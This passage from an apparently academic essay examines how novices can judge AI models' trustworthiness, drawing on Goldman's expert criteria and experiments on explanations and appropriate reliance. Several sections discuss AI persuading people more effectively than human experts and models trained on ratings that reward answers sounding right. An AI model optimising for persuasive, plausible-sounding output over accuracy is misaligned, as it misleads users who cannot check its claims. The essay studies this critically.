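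If a doctor simplified her explanation of a cancer treatment until her patient could follow it, she would leave out what supports her choice. She might tell him that the drug attacks fast-growing cells and that tumours grow fast, but that would support many other drugs and doses equally well. The same problem arises with explanations of models. A patient cannot follow a full account of how a network classified his mole, and a picture with the mole highlighted is easy to follow but does not show that the classification is right.

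The dilemma is weaker when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a person with a proof checker can confirm a proof she couldn't have written. It is also weaker when two experts agree about what would settle their dispute. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than answering from scratch, because the novice can build on what both sides accept. If both chatbots agree that the question depends on whether the mole has changed colour since last year, the patient can compare it with last year's photographs.

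The patient can also check part of an explanation. Suppose it contains ten statements, three of which are exoteric, meaning that he can check them himself. A careful model gets every statement right, while a careless one has an independent 20% chance of getting each statement wrong. A careless model would pass all three checks about 51% of the time. If the patient started out 50% confident that the model was careful, three successful checks should raise his confidence to 66%. One failed check would show that it is careless. But the statements he can check are often about details he typed in himself, such as his age, his skin and his holidays. A model can easily get these right and the medicine wrong, so he learns very little from checking them.

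Asking questions has similar limits. If the patient asks why the pigment matters, the answer will probably contain more esoteric statements. He can learn more by asking the original question again in a new conversation, worded differently and without mentioning what his doctor thinks. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both could still contain the same mistake.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

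Novices can rarely assess experts' arguments directly, so Goldman looks mainly for evidence about the experts themselves. He lists five sources of such evidence, and each has a counterpart for models.

| Source of evidence | Counterpart for a model | Role of a process explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the experts offer | Its stated reasons and replies | Not needed, since reasons for the answer are enough |
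| Agreement among experts | Other models' answers | Can show whether the models use the same signs |
| Appraisal by other experts | Audits and certificates | The auditor needs a partial one |
| Interests and biases | What its developers stand to gain | Can reveal a bias in the outputs |
| Track record | Results on cases with known answers | Not needed |

None of the five requires the novice himself to know how the model computed its output. A process explanation, when it helps, does so mostly because someone with more expertise can use it on his behalf.

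### Persuasive arguments

Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are unreliable signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a market for it, as in courts where each side hires its own experts. AI developers have a similar incentive, because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people who cannot check an answer may rate it highly just because it sounds right.

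Current models also persuade better than people who do it for a living. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI was also more persuasive than elite competitive debaters.

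These experiments measured persuasion, so they do not show how often AI convinces people of something false. But they give good reason not to infer a model's expertise from how convincing it is. A person's convincing arguments are evidence of expertise to the extent that producing them takes knowledge. Dr Ahmed's failure to answer Dr Brown was informative because people run out of replies when they don't know enough to continue. A language model can always generate another reply, so a novice will learn nothing by waiting for it to stop. Having two copies of one model argue opposite sides would at least remove the difference in polish, but the patient would still have to judge which side's esoteric claims were true.

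*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for plausible language taking the place of evaluating evidence, and treats this as a problem even when the answers are accurate. A patient who accepts a correct answer because it reads well is lucky, because he would have accepted a well-written mistake just as readily.

Written reasoning can add to the effect. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that text such as "first I identify the variables, then I evaluate them" makes a model appear to deliberate. In their view, people defer to the model when they also believe it is more capable than they are. Appearing to deliberate is not enough, since nobody would let just any thinking person calculate a drug dose. Often people see only a smaller model's summary of the reasoning, or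 a label such as "analysing".

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. But a novice who didn't ask would lose the statements that he could have checked himself. He would do better to treat the reasons as claims to check, and not trust the model more because they are well written.

### Agreement between models

The patient might ask five chatbots about his mole and believe the majority. Goldman uses the example of a guru to explain why this can fail. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, each follower is exactly as reliable as he is, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

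Goldman makes the point precisely with probabilities. Let A mean that one model flags a mole as cancer and B mean that another does. How strongly their agreement supports a diagnosis of cancer depends on this ratio:

P(A and B | cancer) / P(A and B | harmless) = [P(A | cancer) / P(A | harmless)] × [P(B | A, cancer) / P(B | A, harmless)]

The last factor compares how often the second model agrees with the first when the first is right and when it is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and the agreement is no evidence that the first model is right. This holds even if both rates are only 40%.

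Suppose 10% of moles are cancerous and each of two models flags 90% of cancerous moles and 10% of harmless ones. When one model flags a mole, the chance of cancer rises to 50%. If the models' errors are independent, a flag from the second raises it to 90%. But if the second model also flags 95% of the cancerous moles and 76% of the harmless moles that the first flagged, its flag raises the chance only to about 56%.

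Goldman notes that two experts can share errors without influencing each other if both learned from the same person. Models can also share errors if developers train them on overlapping data or on each other's outputs. Two COVID-19 detectors trained on the same X-rays might both rely on the markers that hospitals put on the images, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about the patient's lungs.

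An engineer could use process explanations to find out whether the models rely on the same signs, as Krishnan suggested for a model and a doctor. She could also count how often both models are wrong about the same moles, which requires no explanation of either. The patient can do neither, so he should treat five agreeing chatbots as only slightly better evidence than one. He can learn more from disagreement, because it shows that at least one chatbot is wrong.

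Agreement is also stronger evidence if the second expert has looked for objections to the first one's reasons, since she might have caught a mistake. The patient can ask one chatbot to criticize another's answer. How much this helps depends on how much more often the critic objects to wrong answers than to right ones.

### Certificates and audits

People usually choose a doctor without judging her medical knowledge, because a medical school and a licensing body have judged it for them. Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to judge the expertise of computational systems for users in the same way.

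They think a certificate should cover the people who use a system as well as the software. The rescue robot in their example can also map radiation. Its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead an officer in a contaminated laboratory. Gamma rays can also hide alpha and beta rays on the map. The certifier should therefore check whether officers learn about these limits in training. By the same reasoning, a certificate for skin software used by dermatologists would not show how well it works on photographs a patient takes in his bathroom.

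A novice also needs a reason to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt expect this trust to be reasonable in most cases in liberal democracies, where certifiers apply recognized standards and critics are free to expose misconduct. Goldman suggests that once novices have verified that a few experts are good, they can also infer that the people those experts train or recommend are probably good. An AI certifier could similarly publish how many planted flaws its auditors found in blind audits and how many false alarms they raised, figures that a patient could understand without understanding the audits.

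Certificates for AI systems are likely to go out of date faster than those for doctors, because a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing its name or appearance. Unless the certificate identifies a version and patients can see which version they are using, they may be relying on a test of a different model.

### Developers' interests

A novice can often find out who pays an expert, even if he can't follow her research. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have distorted their results, or they may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to succeed. A reader who knows only that a company paid for a favourable study can't tell which happened,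 but has a reason to give the study less weight.

AI developers publish many of the tests of their own models, and they profit if people rely on those models. Even in academic research, claims that AI outperforms doctors are poorly supported. According to Lack and colleagues, a systematic review found that very few studies making this claim had a design that could establish it.

Interests can also affect the outputs themselves. A clinic that earns money from operations might buy software that recommends many of them. If an engineer found that the software gave weight to whether a patient had private insurance, this explanation would reveal the bias. Someone without access to the software's parameters could find the same bias by submitting cases that differed only in insurance.

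Comparing developers' claims does not reveal bias that comes from interests they all share. Goldman worries that researchers in a field may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Every AI company gains if people trust AI more than they should, so a patient who compares several companies' claims may never notice if they are all exaggerated.

### Answers that become checkable

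Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. He argues that novices can assess it even though they cannot check the answers to esoteric questions, because a statement that is esoteric at one time can be exoteric at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people in 2000 could only have guessed whether it was true, but anyone in the street that day will be able to see the answer. If someone makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, novices can infer that she has expertise without knowing how she makes them.

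The same applies to repairs. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that the air conditioner works after the engineer's visit. Goldman adds that many of these questions have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely. Picking the right answer out of 1,000 by chance is about as unlikely as guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and getting them all right.

Non-experts can test a model by comparing its outputs with what happens, which requires no explanation of how it reached them. For example, anyone can compare a week of an AI model's weather forecasts with the weather. Lack and colleagues describe a washing machine with AI that underestimates how long it will take to finish. Its owner sees when the machine stops, so he soon learns how far to trust the estimate. People rarely get such feedback from chatbots and often don't look for it. Lack and colleagues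 report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on a source.

Some answers never become exoteric, meaning checkable by a non-expert. If a chatbot tells a patient that his mole is harmless and he leaves it alone, nobody may ever examine the tissue. Even a good result doesn't always show that the advice was right. Levy points out that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who recovers after taking an antibiotic that a chatbot recommended might have recovered without it.

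A patient who is a plumber may also test a chatbot on pipes, find that it is nearly always right, and conclude that it is right about moles. Lack and colleagues warn against generalizing in this way from a narrow task to broader competence. Asking about moles that a pathologist had already examined, such as one his sister had removed last year, would be a more relevant test, though one or two cases would be weak evidence.

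### Whether using the criteria takes expertise

Levy agrees that Goldman's five sources are good evidence, but argues that in persistent public disputes, such as the one about climate change, novices can't use them well without the expertise they lack. Paid opponents of the scientific consensus can out-argue real scientists in a debate. They also dismiss the consensus as groupthink, and a novice cannot easily show that they are wrong, because scientists constantly rely on one another and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to say how much reliance is too much. Both sides have supporters with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of financial motives.

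Track records can be just as hard to assess. Levy reports that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the number of deaths, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. Experts who judge questions outside their field commit what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Levy thinks that novices who try to settle disputes between experts make the same mistake, and that their judgments are at least as unreliable as those of trespassing experts.

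On his view, the five sources only help people extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the doctors it trains, and someone who trusts a dishonest institute will likewise trust the people it endorses. Reminding that person to check credentials will not help.

The available psychology fits Goldman's advice fairly well. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares that advice with what people do, drawing on a review by the psychologist Hugo Mercier. People give weight to a source's past performance, its incentives and whether the majority agrees. But they also prefer messages that fit their existing beliefs, so a patient who is sure that only large moles are dangerous may find a chatbot's explanation convincing because it repeats his mistake.

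Levy's objection applies to much of the evidence about models. A patient who believes a certificate for skin software is extending his trust in the regulator that issued it to the software. Even when he relies on the software's test results, he is extending his trust in the pathologists who supplied the right answers. But such evidence is still useful to someone who has good reason to trust pathologists but none yet to trust the software.

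The objection does not apply where novices can see the results for themselves. Levy allows that some track records are easy for anyone to understand, and says that this is why disputes about them tend not to last. Someone standing in Santa Fe during an eclipse does not need to trust an astronomer to know that it is happening. A track record of this kind can give novices an initial basis for trust.

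Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, show how a community could come to trust experts based on their past performance. They used a large set of probability judgments by real people to simulate communities whose members did not know at the start who the experts were. They had each member gradually give more weight to others who had performed better. The members learned to defer to those who did well whether they learned alone or shared reputations, but they learned faster when they shared.

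Sharing results helps patients judge skin software. A patient who has one mole removed learns from the pathologist's report whether the software was right about that mole. If 400 patients pool their reports and find that the software was right about 95% of the moles, they know its accuracy on such moles to within about two percentage points. They still know little about its accuracy on moles that nobody removed. Trust learned from experience depends on people eventually finding out who was right, which does not happen in many of Levy's disputes.

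Levy would rather improve the signals people receive than teach them to judge experts. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, food laws and trade associations helped make goods reliable. He wants similar institutions for information. His argument therefore supports certification for AI more than it undermines it, provided the certifiers are competent and people come to trust them.

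### Experts, instruments or neither

Goldman devised his sources of evidence for judging human experts, and philosophers dispute whether models are similar enough to human experts for the comparison to be useful. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison against Boisseau's recent criticism. They say it is meant to show only that people could treat an AI system as an authority and trust it, not that the system is an expert.

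Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that trust in a deep learning model has a different basis from trust in either instruments or experts. Some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. In a Geiger counter, for example, a radioactive particle passing through the gas sets off a cascade of electrons. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out procedures based on known mathematical principles. But no law of nature guarantees a trained model's outputs, and nobody knows what principles it follows.

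Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede thinks this is acceptable only because somebody can evaluate the proof itself. Even if a model had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them. He also thinks that good test results are not enough to justify trust, because models that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. He concludes that trust in models needs a new kind of justification, not that it is unjustified, and that experiments on the models may contribute to that justification.

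The contrast between models and instruments is less sharp than Duede suggests. He says that seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Careful tests can establish where an instrument works, even if nobody understands why. The computation in a finished model does not change, so Duede's likely reply, that the physics of a lens never changes, does not separate the two. However, the relation between a model's inputs and the world can change, for instance when a new hospital uses different X-ray markers. Instruments also fail outside their range, but their users usually know where that range ends, whereas with a model somebody has to find out.

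Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that no AI system can be an expert, however accurate, because expertise requires understanding. They think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert. If so, the patient should ask whether to trust the dermatologist and her software together.

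Algorithmic expertise, as defined here, requires only accuracy, so the skin software can have it even if Ferrario and colleagues are right about understanding. The kind of evidence available matters more to a novice. A hospital can test a model on 10,000 old cases in an afternoon, as it might check an instrument, but it could never test a doctor this way. A chatbot can also argue like an expert, but a novice learns least from that part of its behaviour. Majszak and Sartori suggest that AI may be a case where "instrument" and "expert" overlap.

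### Who answers for an opaque output in science

Scientists are novices about much of their colleagues' work. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the common view that members of a large research team have to trust each other to be honest and careful, because none of them can check everything. On this view, such trust is only appropriate towards people who can take responsibility for what they do. A biologist who uses a microscope she does not understand is trusting the people who designed and understand it.

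Koskinen argues that opaque models break this chain of trust, because not even their developers know everything relevant to how they work. She mentions a colourful sticker that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it a toaster, for reasons that were not entirely clear. She is also concerned about the value judgments that classifying data can involve, such as which mistakes are worth risking. She thinks nobody can take informed responsibility for the value judgments that occur inside an opaque model.

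In his second reply to her, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters objects that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist cannot list everything that influenced her diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, but she can point to plaques in the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, and other scientists accept this. Peters thinks developers can offer much the same for a model. They can highlight the features it used, then test whether those features mattered by masking them or comparing several explanation methods.

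According to Peters, Koskinen answers that a researcher must be able to describe the basis of her classifications on request and give her criteria for individual cases. Peters replies that if this means listing every cause of a judgment, no scientist can do it, and if it does not, opacity is no longer the problem. He also worries that Koskinen's view gives developers an excuse. She replies that developers remain morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for tools whose workings they cannot answer for. Peters thinks that trust and responsibility come in degrees, and that developers can answer for a good deal because they choose the training data, test the model and correct its faults.

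Peters is right that Koskinen cannot demand a complete account of how a judgment came about. But if the radiologist gives a criterion for a borderline scan, her colleagues can hold her to it in the next case. A heat map commits nobody to anything, and the model may treat the next scan differently. The radiologist's training and past accuracy, however, are process justifications, which developers can provide for a model. Developers can also answer for a choice such as how many false alarms to accept for each case of disease detected.

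*Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen's view, arguing that scientists can rely on an opaque system without the kind of trust she describes. AlphaFold2 suits the argument because researchers can later check its predictions, as in Goldman's eclipse example. In a regular contest for such programs, researchers submit predictions for proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet published, and the organizers later compare them with the experimental results. Koskinen's demand has more force where no experiment could reveal the right answer. If a model sorts millions of online posts into hateful and harmless for a study of politics, the results depend partly on what it counts as hateful, and someone has to be able to defend that standard.

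## What explanations do to people's reliance in experiments

An explanation can change how much people trust a model without making the model any better. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, showed people videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The same algorithm chose the same moves for all three robots, and only the text on the screen differed. One robot's text gave reasons in everyday English, which a separate program had generated to sound plausible. Another's only announced each move, as in "I will move right". The third robot's text showed the unlabelled numbers the algorithm had used to choose each move. The 96 participants who were studying AI had more confidence in the robot whose text gave reasons than in either of the others.

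A rise in reported trust is not evidence that the trust is justified. A larger rise for good models than for bad ones would be better evidence, but a questionnaire about a single model cannot show that. People's answers also only partly predict what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. Those who reported more reliance followed the advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the differences in behaviour.

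### Measuring appropriate reliance

Many researchers therefore study what people do with a model's outputs. They want to find out what leads to appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

| | User follows the model | User overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

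In a common design, a person answers a question, sees the model's output and may then change her answer. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024) describes the switch percentage, which is how often people switch to the model's answer. By itself, this measure has the same weakness as reported trust, because someone who always switches scores 100% however bad the model is, so researchers also have to record whether the model was right each time.

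Even the share of correct decisions can mislead. Suppose that explanations make people follow a model more often, and by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the results might be:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong outputs followed | 50% | 65% |
| Correct decisions in 100, if the model is right about 80 | 66 | 75 |
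| Correct decisions in 100, if the model is right about 40 | 58 | 55 |

With the better model, the explanations seem to help a lot, but people have become no better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. They follow its outputs more often, and would have gained even more by following every one. With the worse model, following the outputs more often does harm.

Many experiments use a set of reviews of Chicago hotels, half by real guests and half by paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people on their own classify at most 62% of them correctly, while a simple model manages about 87%. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people accepted the model's outputs more often when it gave them more information, which Lai and Tan counted as greater trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses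 the experiment by how good people's decisions were, and finds that telling people how accurate the model was helped more than showing them heat maps of the words that had influenced it. This makes sense, because a heat map doesn't show how often the model is right. Someone who knows that it is right 87% of the time can decide to overrule it only when she is more than 87% sure of her own answer.

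### Accurate models that barely improved decisions

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a more accurate, and so more reliable, model may not lead to better decisions in a setting such as a hospital. When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision, and she may use an accurate model badly. Buijsman is asking whether using the model is justified, which is a different question from whether believing its outputs is justified.

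One of Buijsman's examples is an experiment with hotel reviews by Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Participants judged each review, saw the output of a model with 86% accuracy, and could then change their answer. They earned extra money for every correct answer. Participants in the control group were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time after seeing the model's outputs. Buijsman attributes this to their reluctance to switch, since they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

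That cannot be the whole explanation. If the model had been right about 86% of the reviews they saw, and they had switched at random in 28% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by about 8.5 percentage points. It fell slightly, so either they switched mostly when the model was wrong, or the model was wrong about more of these reviews than usual. Experimenters sometimes include extra errors to have enough to study. In *Dissenting Explanations*, for instance, the model was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews. Results from such a set do not show what people would gain from the model in ordinary use.

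People also respond only weakly to accuracy figures. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), which Buijsman also reports, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

The best-known experiment on over-reliance is by Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates by their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's real score. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from a model that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those with a model knew what accuracy to expect and practised with it before the main task.

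Recruiters with the 75% model did better than those with the 85% model and spent more time on each application. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a very good model gives people less reason to pay attention. However, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a scale that included recruiters' confidence, not in the share of correct decisions. Every group with a model did better on average than the group without one, although some retellings wrongly say that recruiters with the 85% model did worse than those who worked alone.

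Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the 75% model and 74.4% with the 85% model. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the better model would have been right about 85% of the time. So these recruiters may have paid too little attention to the applications, but they also overruled the model too often or in the wrong cases. Collins adds that the instructions not only gave different accuracy figures but also described the better model as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so it is unclear which difference affected people.

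Dell'Acqua gave the recruiters no explanations, but his mathematical model of their behaviour suggests that explanations might help by making checking easier. In it, a recruiter checks a recommendation only if the chance that it is wrong is greater than the ratio of the effort of checking to the harm of a mistake. Suppose that ratio is 20%. She will check the 75% model, which is wrong a quarter of the time, but not the 85% model. If checking always reveals the right answer, she will make no mistakes with the worse model and be wrong 15% of the time with the better one. An explanation that halved the effort of checking would lower the ratio to 10% and make both models worth checking. Real checking is much less effective, since recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

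Similar problems appeared with language models. In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman describes, 758 consultants worked on business tasks, some with GPT-4. Those who used it did 40% better than those who didn't at developing new products, a task GPT-4 was good at, but 23% worse at solving a business problem for which it lacked information. Brief training in using GPT-4 made this loss larger, at 29% compared with 16% without training. Buijsman suspects that trained consultants copied its answers more readily.

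### Greater reliance on wrong outputs

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is wrong. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a rating that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three of the ratings were accurate, judged by what graduate students in work psychology had said in a pilot study, and the other three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the rating.

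The charts for the low ratings contained mistakes that people could find by looking at the CV. In one chart, an above-average final grade counted strongly against the applicant. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to notice this, be surprised and reject the rating. They call such surprise an expectation violation.

People found the inaccurate ratings more surprising than the accurate ones, and statistically this surprise accounted for the whole difference in trust between the two. But the charts did not increase people's surprise. People who saw the charts felt that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 without charts) and stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings. With accurate ratings, the charts made little difference.

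The finding that charts increased reliance on wrong ratings came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The errors were all large and in the same direction, and only about 40% of participants had experience as recruiters. But expertise may not be enough to prevent the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

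Language models generate fluent text to explain their answers, which people may find more convincing than a chart. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or even consistent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large experiment, published as *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

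*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, had a similar result. It tested AI advice based on several kinds of input, which people received either as one recommendation or broken down by input. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and 3.8 for the breakdown. But people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Appropriate reliance rose because people followed more of the right advice, as in the table of invented figures above.

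Other ways of presenting a language model's answers have not clearly done better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent warning about relying on the model, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some received advice that only implied an answer. Each method reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model badly.

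### Explanations that make outputs easier to check

Suppose a program has to find which of four exits a maze leads to. If it outputs only "exit B", a person has to solve the maze herself to check the answer. If it also draws a path, she can just check whether the path crosses a wall. This works even if the program found the exit in a different way, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it.

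Explanations may therefore improve reliance by making outputs easier to check, not by revealing the process behind them. Buijsman cites Vasconcelos et al. (2023) and de Jong et al. (2025) in support of this idea. In both studies, researchers designed explanations for a particular task to make the AI system easier to check. People over-relied on the system less and made better decisions overall.

He also cites an experiment by Spatola (2024), in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it just as much when its answers got worse. The more people had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did afterwards. Puzzles suit the checkability hypothesis because a careful reader can follow the reasoning and find a mistake. However, explanations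 also take time to read, and people might have stayed alert because they were working more slowly.

Two results from *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* also fit the hypothesis. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation was inconsistent. A source gives readers something to compare with the answer, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

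Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested two kinds of example-based explanation. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script from southern India, and asked whether a model had classified each one correctly. The model had misclassified half of them. With each image, participants saw three examples of the numeral the model had predicted. One group saw the examples the model treated as most similar to the image, while the other saw examples more typical of that numeral.

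People given typical examples judged 70% of the model's outputs correctly, compared with 65% for the other group, and took about 13 seconds per image instead of 16. They were better at recognizing misclassified numerals and just as willing to accept correct classifications. But they did not report more trust in the model, so the improvement would not have shown up in a questionnaire about trust.

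The checkability hypothesis predicts this result. The most similar examples give more information about how the model compared images, but if the model has confused two numerals, they may look like the misread image and make the mistake harder to notice. Typical examples show what the numeral should look like. However, Ford and Keane also used information about which parts of an image mattered to the model when they chose typical examples, so the difference may not be due to typicality alone. They also had no group without explanations, so the experiment shows only that one kind of explanation was better than the other.

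Other evidence suggests that making an explanation easy to check is not enough. In the hiring experiment, people could easily check the bar charts against the CV on the same page, but those who saw the charts relied more on the wrong ratings. They also felt that they understood the algorithm better, which may have made them less inclined to check it.

Information that doesn't let people check a prediction can also improve their reliance. Dorsch and Moll review an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which people used a model to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Seeing the model's confidence in each prediction improved people's reliance, but seeing a chart of the features behind each prediction did not. A confidence score does not let anyone check a prediction, and it reveals almost nothing about how the model made it. But if predictions with 90% confidence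 are right about 90% of the time, the score is a process justification for that group of predictions. Neither the scores nor the charts significantly improved people's accuracy, partly because the cases the model was unsure about were also hard for people.

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of making an output easier to check from the effect of teaching people how the model produced it. Researchers could test this by giving some people a faithful account of a language model's internal activity and giving others quotations that a separate program had found in reliable sources. If the checkability hypothesis is right, the people with quotations should catch more of the model's mistakes, even though they would learn nothing about how it works.

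### Novices, AI students and the public

Knowing about AI does not reliably protect people from unhelpful explanations. Ehsan and colleagues also showed their three robots to 53 people with no background in AI. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, but the AI students did so more. The AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although the numbers had no labels and nobody could tell which number belonged to which move. People without an AI background saw no clear difference in intelligence between the robots.

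In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to try three explanation methods in a program for building models. The novices reported more trust, while the experts were more likely to find the explanations incomplete. All participants saw explanations, and none had to decide whether to follow an output, so the study does not show whose trust was better justified.

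Novices may also use explanations to decide whether an institution should adopt a system at all. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people about an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work. Austria's employment agency had commissioned the algorithm but never put it into use. Twelve participants worked alone and 31 in groups. They could consult 36 short explanations of the system's data, calculations, use and context.

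In the groups that worked well, people shared out the reading and explained difficult parts to one another. People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the test questions, but they missed hearing other views. One group of university graduates could not calculate a job-seeker's score because the simplified explanation it used left out the exact weights. This is another example of the novice's dilemma, where an explanation is either too detailed to follow or too simple to be useful. Two groups of mostly unemployed people had the most trouble and tended to give up. The study was small and qualitative, so it does not show that individuals generally do better than groups.

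Researchers have also surveyed people about whether they want explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Representative samples from both countries rated the importance of understandable AI at about 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants cared more about it when the stakes were high, and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

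But when people had to choose between accuracy and explainability, they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or resources scarce. The choice was rather artificial, because they moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Few people would want the second kind for medical use. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more appealing. Someone who prefers an accurate model in a survey may still overrule it in practice.

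### Whether the explanations produced understanding

Experiments with feature attributions and counterfactuals have mostly found little or no improvement in people's reliance or decisions. Buijsman points out that these explanations also did not make people better at predicting what the model would do with new inputs, which someone who understands a model should be able to do. He concludes that current methods do not produce understanding, so the experiments provide little evidence about how understanding would affect reliance or decisions.

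This is a reasonable point, but it does not support using the explanations that researchers have tested. A hospital deciding whether to show its doctors attribution maps needs to know how the maps affect decisions, and it has little reason to expect an improvement.

It also weakens one of Buijsman's arguments. Krishnan suggested that people can weigh a model's output against their own judgment if they know which features the model considered. Buijsman thinks this is unlikely to work because attributions, which are supposed to identify those features, have not improved reliance. But if attributions don't improve people's understanding of the model, the experiments may not have tested Krishnan's suggestion either.

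He also argues from everyday life. Giving and following explanations is hard work, and he thinks people would probably not do it for important decisions unless it improved those decisions. That is plausible for explanations between colleagues, who can ask questions and remember next time what someone said. The argument is weaker for explanations from a model, since the experiments with language models show that an explanation can make people accept a wrong answer.

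Even people who understand a model might not rely on it appropriately, because they also need to know the subject, as they had to know that snow does not make a husky a wolf. Researchers could test this by measuring how well the same people predict a model's outputs and tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. If an explanation improved people's predictions but they still missed as many errors, Buijsman could no longer say that the explanation had failed to produce understanding. If they also caught more errors, researchers would still have to rule out that the explanation had just made those errors easier to see.

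## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

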